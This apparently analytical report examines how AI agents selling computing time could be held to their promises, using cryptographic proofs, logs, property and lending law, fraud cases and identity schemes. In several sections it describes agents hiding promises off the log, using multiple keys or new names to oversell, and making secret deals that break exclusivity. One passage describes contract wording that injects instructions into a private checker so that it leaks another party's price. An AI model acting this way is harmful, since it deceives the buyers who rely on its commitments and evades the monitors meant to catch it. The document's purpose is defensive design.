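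Trusted hardware could certify which program read the figure from the data centre's records. Gopalakrishna's design ties the hardware's signed statement to the sealed value, and the proof to that statement, so nobody can pair a genuine statement with another proof. So far the design has run only with simulated hardware, whose signing key anyone can derive. The test shows that the steps fit together but does not show whether they would withstand an attack. Real hardware would still have to get the figure from the data centre over a secure connection, because a correct program that receives a false figure will certify it.

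### Letting the buyers compare their promises

B and C could also check for a conflict themselves by comparing what the agent has promised each of them. If it promised hours 1 to 70 to B and hours 41 to 100 to C, private set intersection would let them find the shared hours, 41 to 70, without showing each other the rest.

In one common method, B turns each hour on its list into a number, raises that number to a secret power and sends the result to C, which raises it to its own secret power. C does the same with its list, and B raises those results to B's secret power. An hour on both lists produces the same final number, because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. C can't test guesses about B's other hours without B's secret power.

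The method assumes that both buyers enter their true lists. If C enters all 100 hours, it learns B's entire list. The buyers therefore need a version that accepts only hours for which the agent has signed a promise. They also have to know about each other, and each pair of buyers has to make its own comparison.

Secure multiparty computation is more general. Several parties run a program on their private data and learn only the result. To add their promises of 70 and 60, B and C can each split their number between two servers, keeping only the last three digits of every sum. B sends 912 to one server and 158 to the other, which together make 1,070, or 70. C sends 345 and 715, which make 1,060, or 60. The first server's numbers add up to 257 and the second's to 873, and together these make 1,130, or 130. Neither server has learned anything about either promise. In practice the servers would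 then compare the total with 100 and reveal only whether it is higher, which requires more messages. If the two servers collude, they can work out both promises.

The third option is to send both promises to a checker inside trusted hardware. According to *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), such hardware is meant to prevent outsiders from reading the data or altering the program, and to let users verify which program is running. The paper also cites attacks that have extracted secrets by observing the hardware's timing and use of memory. On speed, it cites a measurement in which protected mode slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%.

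| Method | What it reveals | Whom the buyers have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range proof by the agent | Whether the total fits, and the number of entries | Whoever certifies the capacity | 6.2 ms to make and 1.0 ms to check |
| Private set intersection | The hours on both lists, and usually the lists' lengths | Each other, unless the agent's signatures prove the lists | One run for every pair of buyers |
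| Multiparty computation | Whether the total is too high | The servers, not to collude | Little for sums, but a great deal for complicated conditions |
| Checker in trusted hardware | Whatever the checker reports | The chip's maker, and its defences against leaks | Up to 7% slower on the chips tested |

The range proof seems the best of these for a plain quantity such as machine-hours, because the agent can produce it alone and the buyers never have to meet.

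### Hidden conditions

Conditional promises can use range proofs if the conditions are public and only the amounts are secret. For example, an agent with 100 hours might promise 70 to B if it rains and 60 to C if it doesn't. Readers multiply the sealed amounts due if it rains to get a sealed total, then do the same for those due if it doesn't, and the agent proves that each total is at most 100. This soon becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. The agent could instead prove that all its promises together fit within 100 hours, but then these two would fail even though they can never both come due.

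If the conditions are secret too, B and C need to find out whether both can hold at once. *ppSAT* (Luo, Judson and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that lets two parties enter private logical formulas and learn whether any state satisfies both. If B entered "it rains" and C entered "it does not rain", they would learn that none does. Private set intersection is a poor substitute because each party would have to list every state that satisfies its formula, and that list can be exponentially long.

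The parties have to agree in advance on what each variable means, and each learns the length of the other's formula. They may also learn something from how long the search takes. The program can prevent this by always running for the full time allowed, but then every check takes that long. The tests also assumed that both parties follow the procedure, so a buyer who entered a false condition to learn about the other party's would be a further problem.

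Secrecy makes the search far slower. On one formula with 1,000 variables and 1,000 clauses, the private program took about 50 minutes. Luo and colleagues ran an ordinary solver on their 232 test problems from genetics, and it solved all but one within 0.02 seconds. The private program had not finished many of the larger ones after more than two days.

*Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving SAT Solving* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor program solves 98% of the genetics problems, compared with 65% for the older one. On a larger and more varied collection, it solves 84% instead of 28%, though only 36% within 1,000 seconds. This speed might be enough for a large contract negotiated over several days, but not for an agent that sells computing by the hour. None of the test problems were promises, and real conditions may be much simpler than the benchmarks.

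The agent could also do the search itself and prove the result. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers statements of the form "for every state there is an action", which is the general test for conditional promises. For 82% of the problems where a solver could find a suitable strategy, readers could verify that strategy within 100 seconds. But the formula is public, so the agent would reveal all of its promises and hide only how it plans to keep them.

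For promises that only use up hours, the agent needs to prove something simpler, that no state exists in which it owes more than 100 hours. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to prove that a formula has no solution while revealing only the size of the proof, and tests it on software such as Linux drivers. According to Karthikeyan and colleagues, the method works for private formulas. To use it here, the agent would also have to prove that the hidden formula matches the promises in the log. Otherwise it could prove something true about promises it never made.

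### Hidden prose

Promises in ordinary language are harder still. Gopalakrishna concedes that questions of judgement, such as whether a message is suitable for a client, don't translate into these proofs. A language model could make the judgement, but proving in zero knowledge that the model ran correctly is slow. It takes about 15 minutes for one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

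Trusted hardware is the more practical option. Schlegel and Sun propose running language models inside it that read both sides' private information, reach a conclusion and then delete what they read. Their paper is a theoretical analysis of how this deletion would change negotiations, so it doesn't measure how well a model would spot conflicting promises. The hardware wouldn't make the model more accurate, and false alarms would be harder to deal with because C couldn't read B's contract to check whether the model had misread it.

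Instructions hidden in a promise could also make a private checker leak secrets. C might insist on wording that tells the model to include B's price in its report. The checker's program should therefore allow only a few fixed answers, such as "no conflict found" or "ask the agent about Friday".

The agent and C can avoid most of this if they attach a structured summary to their contract, as they might for an open log. They would put the 60 hours in a Pedersen commitment, keep the contract text private and use the range proof for the check. C already has the text, so it can check that the summary matches it. A promise of "priority on Friday" has no number to put in a commitment, so C would have to decide whether to accept a promise that nobody else can check.

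## What stops agents from making promises off the log?

A range proof adds up only the promises in the log. If the agent left C's 60 hours out of the log, the proof would still succeed even though Friday was oversold.

### Why a perfect log can't rule out a missing promise

Zhao and colleagues prove that checking an agent's own records can't rule out promises made off the log. For example, a test might check the claim that the agent's live commitments for Friday total at most 100 hours. In one possible history, the agent has promised 70 hours to B and nothing else. In another, it has also promised 60 hours to C and left that promise out of the log. The log is identical in both, so a test that reads only the log must give the same verdict. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the log doesn't settle the claim.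 Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because the missing promise alters none of them.

Supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every promise the agent made, but refuting it takes much less. If C produces its signed promise of 60 hours and the log contains B's promise of 70, the claim is false, whatever else is missing.

Even a refutation can require a complete record. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the violation is that something is missing, the record that should contain it must be complete. C would therefore also need a complete record of releases.

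Their worked example is a firm whose AI agent sends emails with attachments. The agent's signed log passes every integrity check but lists only three of these emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. They also cite an experiment on the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

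Promises have no such gateway. Property law has the same problem, since two people can always sign a deed in private, and it addresses this by making an unrecorded deed worth less.

### One house sold twice

Suppose an owner sells her house to Ben on Monday and secretly sells it again to Cara on Wednesday. Both buyers pay in full. Under the old common-law rule, the house is Ben's, because after Monday the owner had nothing left to sell. Cara couldn't protect herself because she had no way to know about Ben's deed.

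American states changed this with recording statutes. A buyer can file the deed at a public office, and a buyer who doesn't may lose the house to a later one. States use three kinds of rule:

- Under a race rule, the buyer who records first wins, even if that buyer knew about the other sale.
- Under a notice rule, a later buyer wins if she paid without knowing about the earlier sale. The law treats her as knowing about any deed already on record, whether or not she looked.
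- Under a race-notice rule, the later buyer wins only if she didn't know and also records first.

Ben didn't record his deed on Monday, so the result depends on what happened next.

| What happened | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara didn't know about Ben, and Ben recorded first, on Thursday | Ben | Cara | Ben |
| Cara didn't know about Ben, and Cara recorded first | Cara | Cara | Cara |
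| Cara knew about Ben, and Cara recorded first | Cara | Ben | Ben |

(The table assumes that Ben hasn't moved in, because in many states that alone could count as notice to Cara.)

If Ben had recorded on Monday afternoon, he would have won under all three rules. That gives him a strong reason to record immediately, though nobody forces him to, and it gives Cara a reason to search the records before she pays. An unrecorded deed still binds the owner, so whoever loses the house can sue the owner for the money.

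Some countries go further and make ownership depend on registration. Under the Torrens system, which South Australia introduced in 1858, a buyer becomes the legal owner only when the registrar enters the transfer. Until then, Ben has a contract with the seller but doesn't own the house. Bitcoin applies the same rule to payments.

A buyer can still lose out between checking the register and appearing on it, as C did during the five minutes between tree heads. England's land registry lets a buyer who searches the register reserve priority for 30 working days. A log could offer this too, provided its operator answered searches from its current records rather than the last published version.

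### Lenders who file first

Lenders have the same problem with collateral, the property a lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay. In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code generally ranks lenders by who first filed a short public notice or otherwise perfected their claim, which means taking the legal steps that protect it against other creditors.

Suppose a data centre borrows against its machines from one bank on Monday, and the bank doesn't file. A second bank files on Wednesday and lends on Friday. The second bank has first claim on the machines, even if it knew about Monday's loan. If the data centre goes bankrupt, the first bank will usually lose its claim to the machines altogether and share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

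If the borrower authorises it, a lender can file a notice before it lends, and its priority dates from the filing. The second bank can therefore file, search for earlier notices, and lend only if it finds none. C's rule of paying only after its own entry is in the log works the same way.

The notice names the borrower and the lender and describes the collateral, sometimes just as "all assets". It doesn't have to list particular machines or invoices, or state the size of the loan, so a later lender learns whom to ask but has to get those details elsewhere. The ranking also has exceptions. For example, a lender that finances the purchase of a machine can outrank an earlier lender with a claim on everything the borrower owns.

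### Collateral pledged more than once

These filing rules were in force when two American companies went bankrupt in September 2025 amid claims that they had pledged the same collateral several times.

Tricolor lent money to car buyers with poor credit and raised money against those loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued three of its former executives in August 2026. In its announcement, *SEC Charges Former Executives With Fraud in Connection With $1.9 Billion Collapse* (Newsfile, 2026), the SEC alleges that they pledged hundreds of millions of dollars of car loans to more than one lender or bond issue, after telling investors that nobody else had a claim on the loans. According to the complaint, these bonds raised more than $1.9 billion, of which over $945 million was still outstanding when Tricolor failed.

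Three former executives have pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy charges and are cooperating with prosecutors, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress in Tricolor* (2026). The founder, Daniel Chu, has pleaded not guilty. The judge scheduled a hearing starting on 7 October 2026 on whether to exclude evidence from Chu's devices. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges* (2026) reported that the trial would start on 19 October.

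First Brands, a maker of car parts, is the larger case. National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* reports that the company's first bankruptcy filings described about $6.1 billion of debt on its balance sheet, $2.3 billion borrowed through separate companies, $2.3 billion tied to the sale of customer invoices and $800 million of supply-chain finance. These figures overlap, and no single document reconciled them. A January 2026 indictment accuses the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward of using fake or inflated invoices and pledging some collateral two or three times. Finance News Network's *First Brands Founder Pleads Not Guilty* reports that prosecutors put the losses at more than $10 billion.

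Both brothers pleaded not guilty, and a former vice president of finance pleaded guilty. The judge first set the trial for 13 July 2026, but the radio station WFIW reported that the defence wanted to postpone it until early 2027. On 1 September, a bankruptcy judge moved the remaining cases into chapter 7 liquidation. The bankruptcy judge had already ruled on the company's repayment plan without deciding whether anyone had committed fraud, and the charges against the brothers were still allegations at that point.

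If the allegations are true, the filing system failed because it didn't identify individual assets. One lender's notice might cover "the loans in pool A" and another's "the loans in pool B", and neither would show that the same car loan was in both pools. Several of First Brands' lenders relied on the company's own reports. National Law Review recommends that lenders confirm invoices with the customers who owe the money and use unique identifiers for assets across all of a borrower's loans. A log entry that lists hours 1 to 70 identifies each hour of machine time, while one that lists "all Friday capacity" would have the same weakness as the filings.

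Priority is also worth only as much as the collateral. Cohen and Clark report in *First Brands* that the company had about $143 million against nearly $6 billion of secured debt by the time the court considered its plan. A lender whose invoice was invented has nothing to claim, no matter how early it filed.

### Registries for invoices

Invoices are especially easy to sell twice. A supplier waiting 60 days for payment can sell the invoice to one finance company at a discount, then email the same document to another. Article 9 covers such sales and would determine which buyer has the stronger claim, but searching the register is a poor way to find one invoice among thousands.

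Lenders have therefore built registries that compare individual invoices. Before a lender pays, it submits the invoice's details or a hash of them, and the registry warns the lender if another has already submitted the same details. India's three licensed online exchanges for invoices began sharing a registry in 2018, using technology from MonetaGo. In Singapore, DBS and Standard Chartered led a group of 14 banks that tested a trade finance registry in 2020, after several commodity traders collapsed.

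These registries protect only lenders that take part. A supplier can sell an invoice to one member and then to a company outside the registry without causing a match. The supplier might also change the invoice number, which produces a different hash. An invented invoice will pass if nobody has submitted it before.

If lenders can check an invoice only by submitting it to a registry, each check also adds an entry that helps the next lender. If they could search without submitting, they would be tempted to read other lenders' entries and keep their own deals private. Requiring a submission for each check would also suit a log of promises, where C might otherwise look up the agent's promises to B and never log the agent's promises to C.

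### Certificates that browsers refuse

The web has a technical version of these rules. A certificate authority, which issues websites' certificates, can issue one in secret, but Chrome has required logging for all publicly trusted certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year, and Firefox followed on desktop in 2025.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs and normally includes their signed timestamps in the finished certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser checks for enough valid timestamps from approved logs. Chrome requires at least two, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. If there are too few, the visitor sees an error page, so neither the website's owner nor a thief can use an unlogged certificate with people whose browsers make this check.

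Logs usually have a day to add a certificate after signing its timestamp, so the browser may accept a certificate that isn't in the log yet. Software that doesn't check for the timestamp will also accept unlogged certificates.

Requiring website certificates to be logged works well because a few browser makers can impose the requirement on nearly every website, and they gain nothing from an unlogged certificate. In a deal between two AI agents, the creditor itself has to reject an unlogged promise, and it may have enough to gain from the deal to accept the promise anyway.

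### A reliance rule for machine-hours

A reliance rule would give creditors a reason to insist on logging. Under such a rule, an unlogged promise earns less protection than a logged one, or none. For the machine-hours, it could have four parts:

1. Logged promises come before unlogged ones, and rank among themselves by their order in the log.
2. The agent's deposit compensates only creditors with logged promises.
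3. An unlogged promise still binds the agent, so its creditor can sue for damages.
4. Either party can submit the signed promise to the log.

The third part is needed because a rule that cancelled unlogged promises would let the agent escape its obligations by not logging them. The fourth stops the agent from weakening B's position by logging the promise late.

Suppose the agent promises B 70 hours and then promises C 60, with 100 hours available, and neither buyer checks the log before paying.

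| Promises in the log | B gets | C gets | Who can claim on the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with B's first | 70 hours | 30 hours | C, for 30 hours |
| Only B's | 70 hours | 30 hours | Nobody |
| Only C's | 40 hours | 60 hours | Nobody |
| Neither | Whatever the agent decides | Whatever the agent decides | Nobody |

B does at least as well by logging, whatever C does. If B stays off the log and C's promise goes on it, B loses 30 hours, worth $300 at $10 an hour. If the chance of this is q, B gains from logging when

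q × $300 > the cost of logging.

If logging costs $1, B should log when the chance that the agent will oversell and log the other promise is more than one in 300. If logging also reveals B's plans to rivals, at a further cost of $30, that chance has to exceed one in ten. The private checks described earlier therefore support the reliance rule by making it cheaper to follow.

C gains even more by checking the log before it pays. It will see B's 70 hours and can either buy the remaining 30 or go elsewhere. C still can't know whether the agent has made other promises in private, but those would rank behind its own. C therefore only needs to confirm that no earlier logged promises use up the hours it wants, which it can do with a complete copy of the agent's logged promises.

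The rule above is a race rule, like the one in Article 9, so that a program can apply it by comparing positions in the log. If C logged first, it could take hours that it knew the agent had promised to B. A race-notice rule would prevent this, but someone would have to prove what C knew, and an AI agent's knowledge may be spread across its messages, memory and instructions. The simpler race rule seems preferable for businesses, since B can protect itself by logging immediately. It is harsher on private customers who have never heard of the log, but the marketplace could make their entries automatically.

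Somebody also has to apply the ranking on Friday. The data centre's scheduling software could refuse any job without a logged promise, as a browser refuses an unlogged certificate. But the agent's operator may control that software and may be overselling too. A marketplace that held the buyers' payments and paid out only for logged promises would be more independent. Even then, the agent could give B's hours to a walk-in customer on Friday morning. Nobody can return those hours, so B would have to accept money from the deposit instead.

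### Making trading partners report each other

In *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades* (2012), the economist Yaron Leitner studies how to get people to disclose hidden contracts voluntarily. These people can promise the same asset to several partners and then default. In one of his examples, a bank buys insurance against loan losses from AIG. The bank knows that AIG could pay if it had no other clients, but can't see how many it has.

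In Leitner's model, investors insure each other's projects. Suppose each investor has $100 and a project that pays $150 at the end. Halfway through, each project either yields $40 or needs another $40 to continue, and one half of the projects always has a surplus when the other half has a shortage. Each investor therefore needs one contract with a partner from the other half. The partner with the surplus hands over $40, and both end up with $150.

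A dishonest investor can keep its $100, invest nothing, and sign contracts with n partners. Half the time it collects $40 from each of them. The rest of the time it owes them money and defaults. On average it gets

100 + ½ × 40 × n = 100 + 20n dollars.

That is $140 with two contracts and $160 with three, so cheating beats the honest $150 only from the third contract on.

Leitner adds a central registry that accepts reports of who has signed with whom. It counts each investor's reported contracts and announces the names of investors that have reached a limit. Sending a report costs a small fee, so two partners might prefer not to report their contract, but whether they can safely leave it unreported depends on the limit.

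| Limit | If everyone reports | If two partners hide their contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheating doesn't pay | Each can sign one more, for a total of two, and still gains nothing by cheating, so hiding is safe |
| 2 | Cheating doesn't pay | Each can sign two more, for a total of three, and gains by cheating, so neither can trust the other |
| 3 | Cheating pays, so nobody will sign | Cheating pays |

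The best limit is therefore 2. If an investor doesn't report its partner, the partner can sign one contract too many, and it will do so and default. Each investor therefore reports the other to protect itself, even if the two could agree to deceive the registry. C has a similar reason to log its 60 hours, because if the log shows those hours as unsold, the seller can sell them again.

With a limit of 2, the registry has to keep some of its information secret. Honest investors need only one contract each. If an investor found out that a prospective partner already had one, it would conclude that the partner was planning to default and refuse to sign. Nobody could then get a second contract, so the effective limit would drop to 1. At that limit, partners can safely hide their contracts. Leitner concludes that the registry should reveal only whether someone has reached the limit, and that a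 public bulletin board can't replace it.

This is an argument against a log that anyone can read, but it assumes that an honest agent makes only one promise. An agent with 100 machine-hours to sell will normally have several buyers, so an existing promise to B gives C no reason to suspect fraud. The result also fails if the registry sets aside capital to guarantee payment, because investors then have less to fear from a partner with other contracts. It can hold again if a large enough group colludes to exhaust that capital. The argument is stronger for promises that an honest agent does make only once, such as an exclusive licence. For other promises, it is another reason to answer only "fits" or "doesn't fit", as a range proof does.

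Without the registry, Leitner's investors have to lock up cash as collateral for each contract, which limits how many contracts they can afford. In this example, his formula gives about $12 of collateral for every $100, so each investor puts only $88 into its project and ends up with about $144 on average instead of $150. Voluntary reporting avoids that $6 loss, and leaves investors better off if the reporting fee is less than $6.

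The registry doesn't have to be a single organisation. Leitner shows that four registries with a limit of one each can replace one registry with a limit of four. Competing logs would have to divide an agent's capacity in the same way. If two logs each accepted promises for all 100 hours, the agent could sell 200 hours and appear honest on both.

### Deals that both sides want to hide

All these rules rely on a creditor that fears losing something if its promise isn't on record. Suppose the agent has logged a promise to B not to sell any of Friday's remaining 30 hours to D, B's main competitor. D offers to buy those hours and pay for each one as the machines run. D gains nothing from logging the deal, because it can stop paying the moment the machines stop and so doesn't need priority or a claim on the deposit. The agent also wants to keep the deal off the log, because selling to D breaks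 its promise to B.

Hourly payment is only one way to enforce such a deal. The two sides might have the same owner, put the money in a secret account with a third party, or do enough business together that neither wants to spoil it. In the investors' example, a partner with a hidden contract gets $160 by cheating instead of $150. If cheating would lose it future business worth more than the extra $10, the other side can trust it, and the threat that made them both report is gone. Leitner's proof that partners can't collude doesn't cover this case, because in his model they have no way of their own to punish each other.

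Leitner cites a case in which the US Justice Department alleged such an arrangement. The energy company Enron sold power barges off Nigeria to the bank Merrill Lynch, and the sale made Enron look more profitable than it was. According to the department, Enron had made a secret oral promise that Merrill would get its money back with an agreed profit. An appeals court overturned the Merrill bankers' fraud convictions in 2006.

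The chance of discovering a secret deal depends on what it takes from others. If the agent gives D some of B's 70 hours, B will notice on Friday that its jobs aren't running and can use the agent's logged promise to claim compensation. If D uses only the spare hours, B still gets its 70 hours and may never learn that the agent broke its promise of exclusivity. An independent record of which customers used the machines would expose D, unless D bought the hours through another company. Zhao and colleagues accept that even a good independent record can't prove that nothing happened outside the paths it covers.

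The log could make secret deals less stable by rewarding whoever reveals them. If the agent signed a promise to D, D could publish it after Friday and collect part of the deposit the agent had put up for its promise to B. An agent that expected this would refuse to sign. D would then have no proof to publish but could still buy the hours one at a time.

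## Can an agent escape its record through new names or sub-agents?

An agent can log its promises of 70 hours to B and 60 to C but hide the conflict by signing them with different keys, as if they came from two debtors. It could also oversell under one key until buyers stop trusting that key, then switch to a new one.

An agent could try to escape its record through a Sybil attack, in which one party operates under several identities that others take for separate parties. It could also try whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one.

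### Why keys don't show how many parties there are

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers computers that know each other only through messages. A typical identity in such a system is the hash of a public key. Anyone can generate any number of keys, so valid signatures from two different keys may come from the same party.

Without a trusted authority, two parties can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proves that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass for ρ parties. If the weakest honest seller needs an hour to solve a puzzle, a seller with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 in that hour and trade under 50 names. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise one computer could solve puzzles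 one after another and collect any number of identities. A market that agents join on different days can't run such a test.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, a party that already controls q accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority to certify identities. Some systems rely on one implicitly, for instance when they identify computers by their internet addresses.

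### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation can survive when players can freely change names. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat.

| A player's payoff | If the other cooperates | If the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

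After each round, a share α of the players leave and new players replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile unless the player is likely to leave before then. If players can freely take new names, a cheater can keep the extra point and return as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well.

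The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but a single mistake would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick instead have newcomers "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If few players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about half the time. A player who takes a new name then loses 1 on average, which cancels the gain from cheating.

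The established player gains 1 from the newcomer's loss, and newcomers who stay will collect dues from others later, but the rest is not recovered. Over a lifetime, each player loses 1/(2 − α), or about half a unit. With α = 0.1, the average player stays for ten rounds and earns about 9.5 instead of 10, a loss of about 5%. If a quarter of the players left each round, the loss would rise to 14% of what full cooperation yields. This matters for AI agents because many may exist only briefly.

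An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to keep its owner honest. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that creates this difference by making newcomers pay established players. Similarly, an eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately. Buyers of machine-hours might likewise pay a new agent only after delivery.

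### Removing the profit from a new name

Suppose an agent gains $50 by promising the same hours twice, and a new name costs $5. It makes $45 each time and can repeat this indefinitely. If monitors catch every conflict and the agent loses only its name, a new name has to cost at least $50 to remove the profit. If they catch only half, it has to cost at least $100, by the same reasoning that sets the size of a deposit.

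A waiting period can supply part of that cost. Suppose an established agent earns $10 a week and a new one may not sell anything for w weeks. Cheating stops paying when

5 + 10w ≥ 50,

so the wait has to be at least four and a half weeks. If newcomers can trade but earn only half as much, it has to be nine weeks. An honest newcomer loses the same $45.

But an agent loses nothing by waiting if it can trade under another name in the meantime. It could register ten names today, let them age together and then cheat once with each, making $450. Counting completed sales instead of weeks would make this harder, although the agent might then buy from itself.

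Charging a fee for each name has a different weakness, because a fee high enough to deter wealthy players can exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, one unit of money matters to wealthy players only a hundredth as much as to poor ones, and α is again 0.1. The fee has to be about 111 units to stop wealthy players from cheating and re-entering. A poor player can expect to earn at most 10 units in a lifetime, so it stays out.

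Deposits burden honest agents less, because those agents get their money back. Friedman and Resnick object that a central authority has to decide who forfeits a deposit, but a program can make that decision if two signatures prove the offence. Requiring a deposit for each name makes whitewashing expensive, but an agent that splits conflicting promises between two names keeps both deposits.

A fixed cost per name also becomes too small to deter theft as an agent's business grows. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a good reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 10% fee on the orders it handles, could steal half their value, and would need $5 for a new name. The table leaves out future business and the cost of doing the work.

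| Weekly orders | Honest fee | Gain from cheating | Gain from cheating with a 40% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $45 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $495 | $95 |

A deposit proportional to the orders makes cheating less profitable than honesty in both rows. Gatta and colleagues' model also includes what honest agents could have earned with the locked money, so a larger deposit makes honest trading less attractive too.

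An agent's average score is separate from the length of the record behind it. An agent that takes a new name loses both, whereas one that cheats and keeps its name loses some of its score but keeps its long history. If buyers give weight to long histories, old names become valuable, and a cheat may try to buy one.

### Tying keys to a person or company

Binding each key to the agent's principal, the party it acts for, would let monitors add up everything that principal has promised. Chan and colleagues note that the link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the principal's identity and reveal it only when someone needs it for a legal claim. For a log of promises, the intermediary would also have to tell monitors which keys share a principal, but it wouldn't have to name the principal.

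Friedman and Resnick propose a more private version, in which an intermediary gives each person only one certified name per market. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new public key inside and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the key. She can show that the key is certified, but even the intermediary doesn't know which key is hers. In their model, players can distrust anyone without a certified name, so they cooperate almost fully without making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

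This works only if "one person" is well defined. Companies can set up subsidiaries, and a company with separate names in two markets could sell the same machines twice, once in each. A single name for all markets would prevent that but would let others connect activities its owner wants to keep apart. Chan and colleagues also warn that identity binding could discourage whistleblowers and expose users if the data leaked.

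*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits what a crowd of false identities can gain. Agents in its network extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and new identities behind the same links can't raise the total that honest agents extend. If honest agents will risk $500 on a company's group of agents, the company can add a thousand more and the whole group will still share $500. But an honest newcomer whom nobody knows would start with no trust.

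### What agent registries do today

Agents can already register on several blockchains under ERC-8004, a proposed standard with registries for identity, reputation and independent checks of agents' work. It has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May and found that most were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file that listed a service.

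Monitors can't assume that each wallet represents one principal. The top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum, but a large holder may be a platform that registers agents for its customers. One account on Base, another blockchain, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. One company can also use many wallets.

The standard also stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from another wallet. Submitting a rating costs a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and less than a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base as apparent Sybils. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum and 86.8% on Base with no ratings.

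ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can transfer, so an agent with a bad record could acquire a name with a good one. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the standard's "protocol identity" from an economic identity, meaning a link to someone who bears the consequences.

The IETF draft *The Agent Record* gives stronger evidence that the same key-holder is behind a name, because it logs every change of key. An agent that loses all its keys can't reclaim its name unless it had already recorded a way to recover it. But the draft sets no limit on how many records an owner may open. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for a broader identity that ties together the operator, the software version, the wallet's authority, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), existing work hasn't fully solved how to bind user, code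 and responsibility in a way others can verify. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swarms of individually valid identities and owners who deny responsibility among the threats its framework has to meet.

### Two agents selling the same machines

A company can have several agents for ordinary reasons, such as serving different regions. Suppose one agent promises B all 100 of the company's machine-hours for Friday, and another promises C the same hours. Whether a monitor finds the conflict depends on where the log records the capacity.

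| Limit of 100 hours attached to | What the monitor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's key | 100 with 100, twice | No conflict |
| The company | 200 with 100 | Conflict |
| The machines | 200 with 100 | Conflict |

Attaching the limit to the machines also works if a second company, such as a subsidiary or a reseller, sells the same hours. It requires a common identifier for the machines, like the ones lenders need for collateral. But some promises don't concern a particular asset. If the first agent promises B that the company won't supply D, and the second agent sells to D, only a record that links both agents to the company shows the conflict.

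A delegation record would make these links explicit. The company would sign an entry that allows the first agent to sell 60 hours and another that allows the second to sell 40. An agent could pass part of its share to a sub-agent by signing a similar entry. A monitor would then check every agent against one rule:

hours promised + hours passed on ≤ hours received.

If the first agent promises 40 hours itself and gives a sub-agent 30, the total of 70 exceeds its 60. Buyers would also have to reject any promise without a chain of delegation leading back to whoever controls the machines. Creating more keys would then give the company no more hours to sell, so the monitor wouldn't need to know which unexplained keys belonged to the company.

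Chan and colleagues suggest part of this, an agent ID that could link the activities of sub-agents to the agent, which would help investigators when an agent splits a harmful task into pieces. The access tokens that agents now use to log in to online services can't provide that link, because each token works for only one service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that safety controls depend on.

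### When the agents simply didn't coordinate

The company's two agents might oversell by accident. Suppose both read its calendar at 09:00 and see 100 free hours. The first sells them to B at 09:02 and the second sells them to C at 09:03, before either updates the calendar. The log would look the same if the company had planned a fraud, so a monitor should report the conflict under the company's name without claiming that anyone lied.

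Excusing all such accidents would let dishonest companies pass off deliberate cheating as a mistake. For this reason, Friedman and Resnick's model includes punishment for players who cheat by mistake. A marketplace could be more lenient. It could require the company to compensate any buyer left short, whatever the cause, but waive further penalties if the company replaced the missing hours before Friday.

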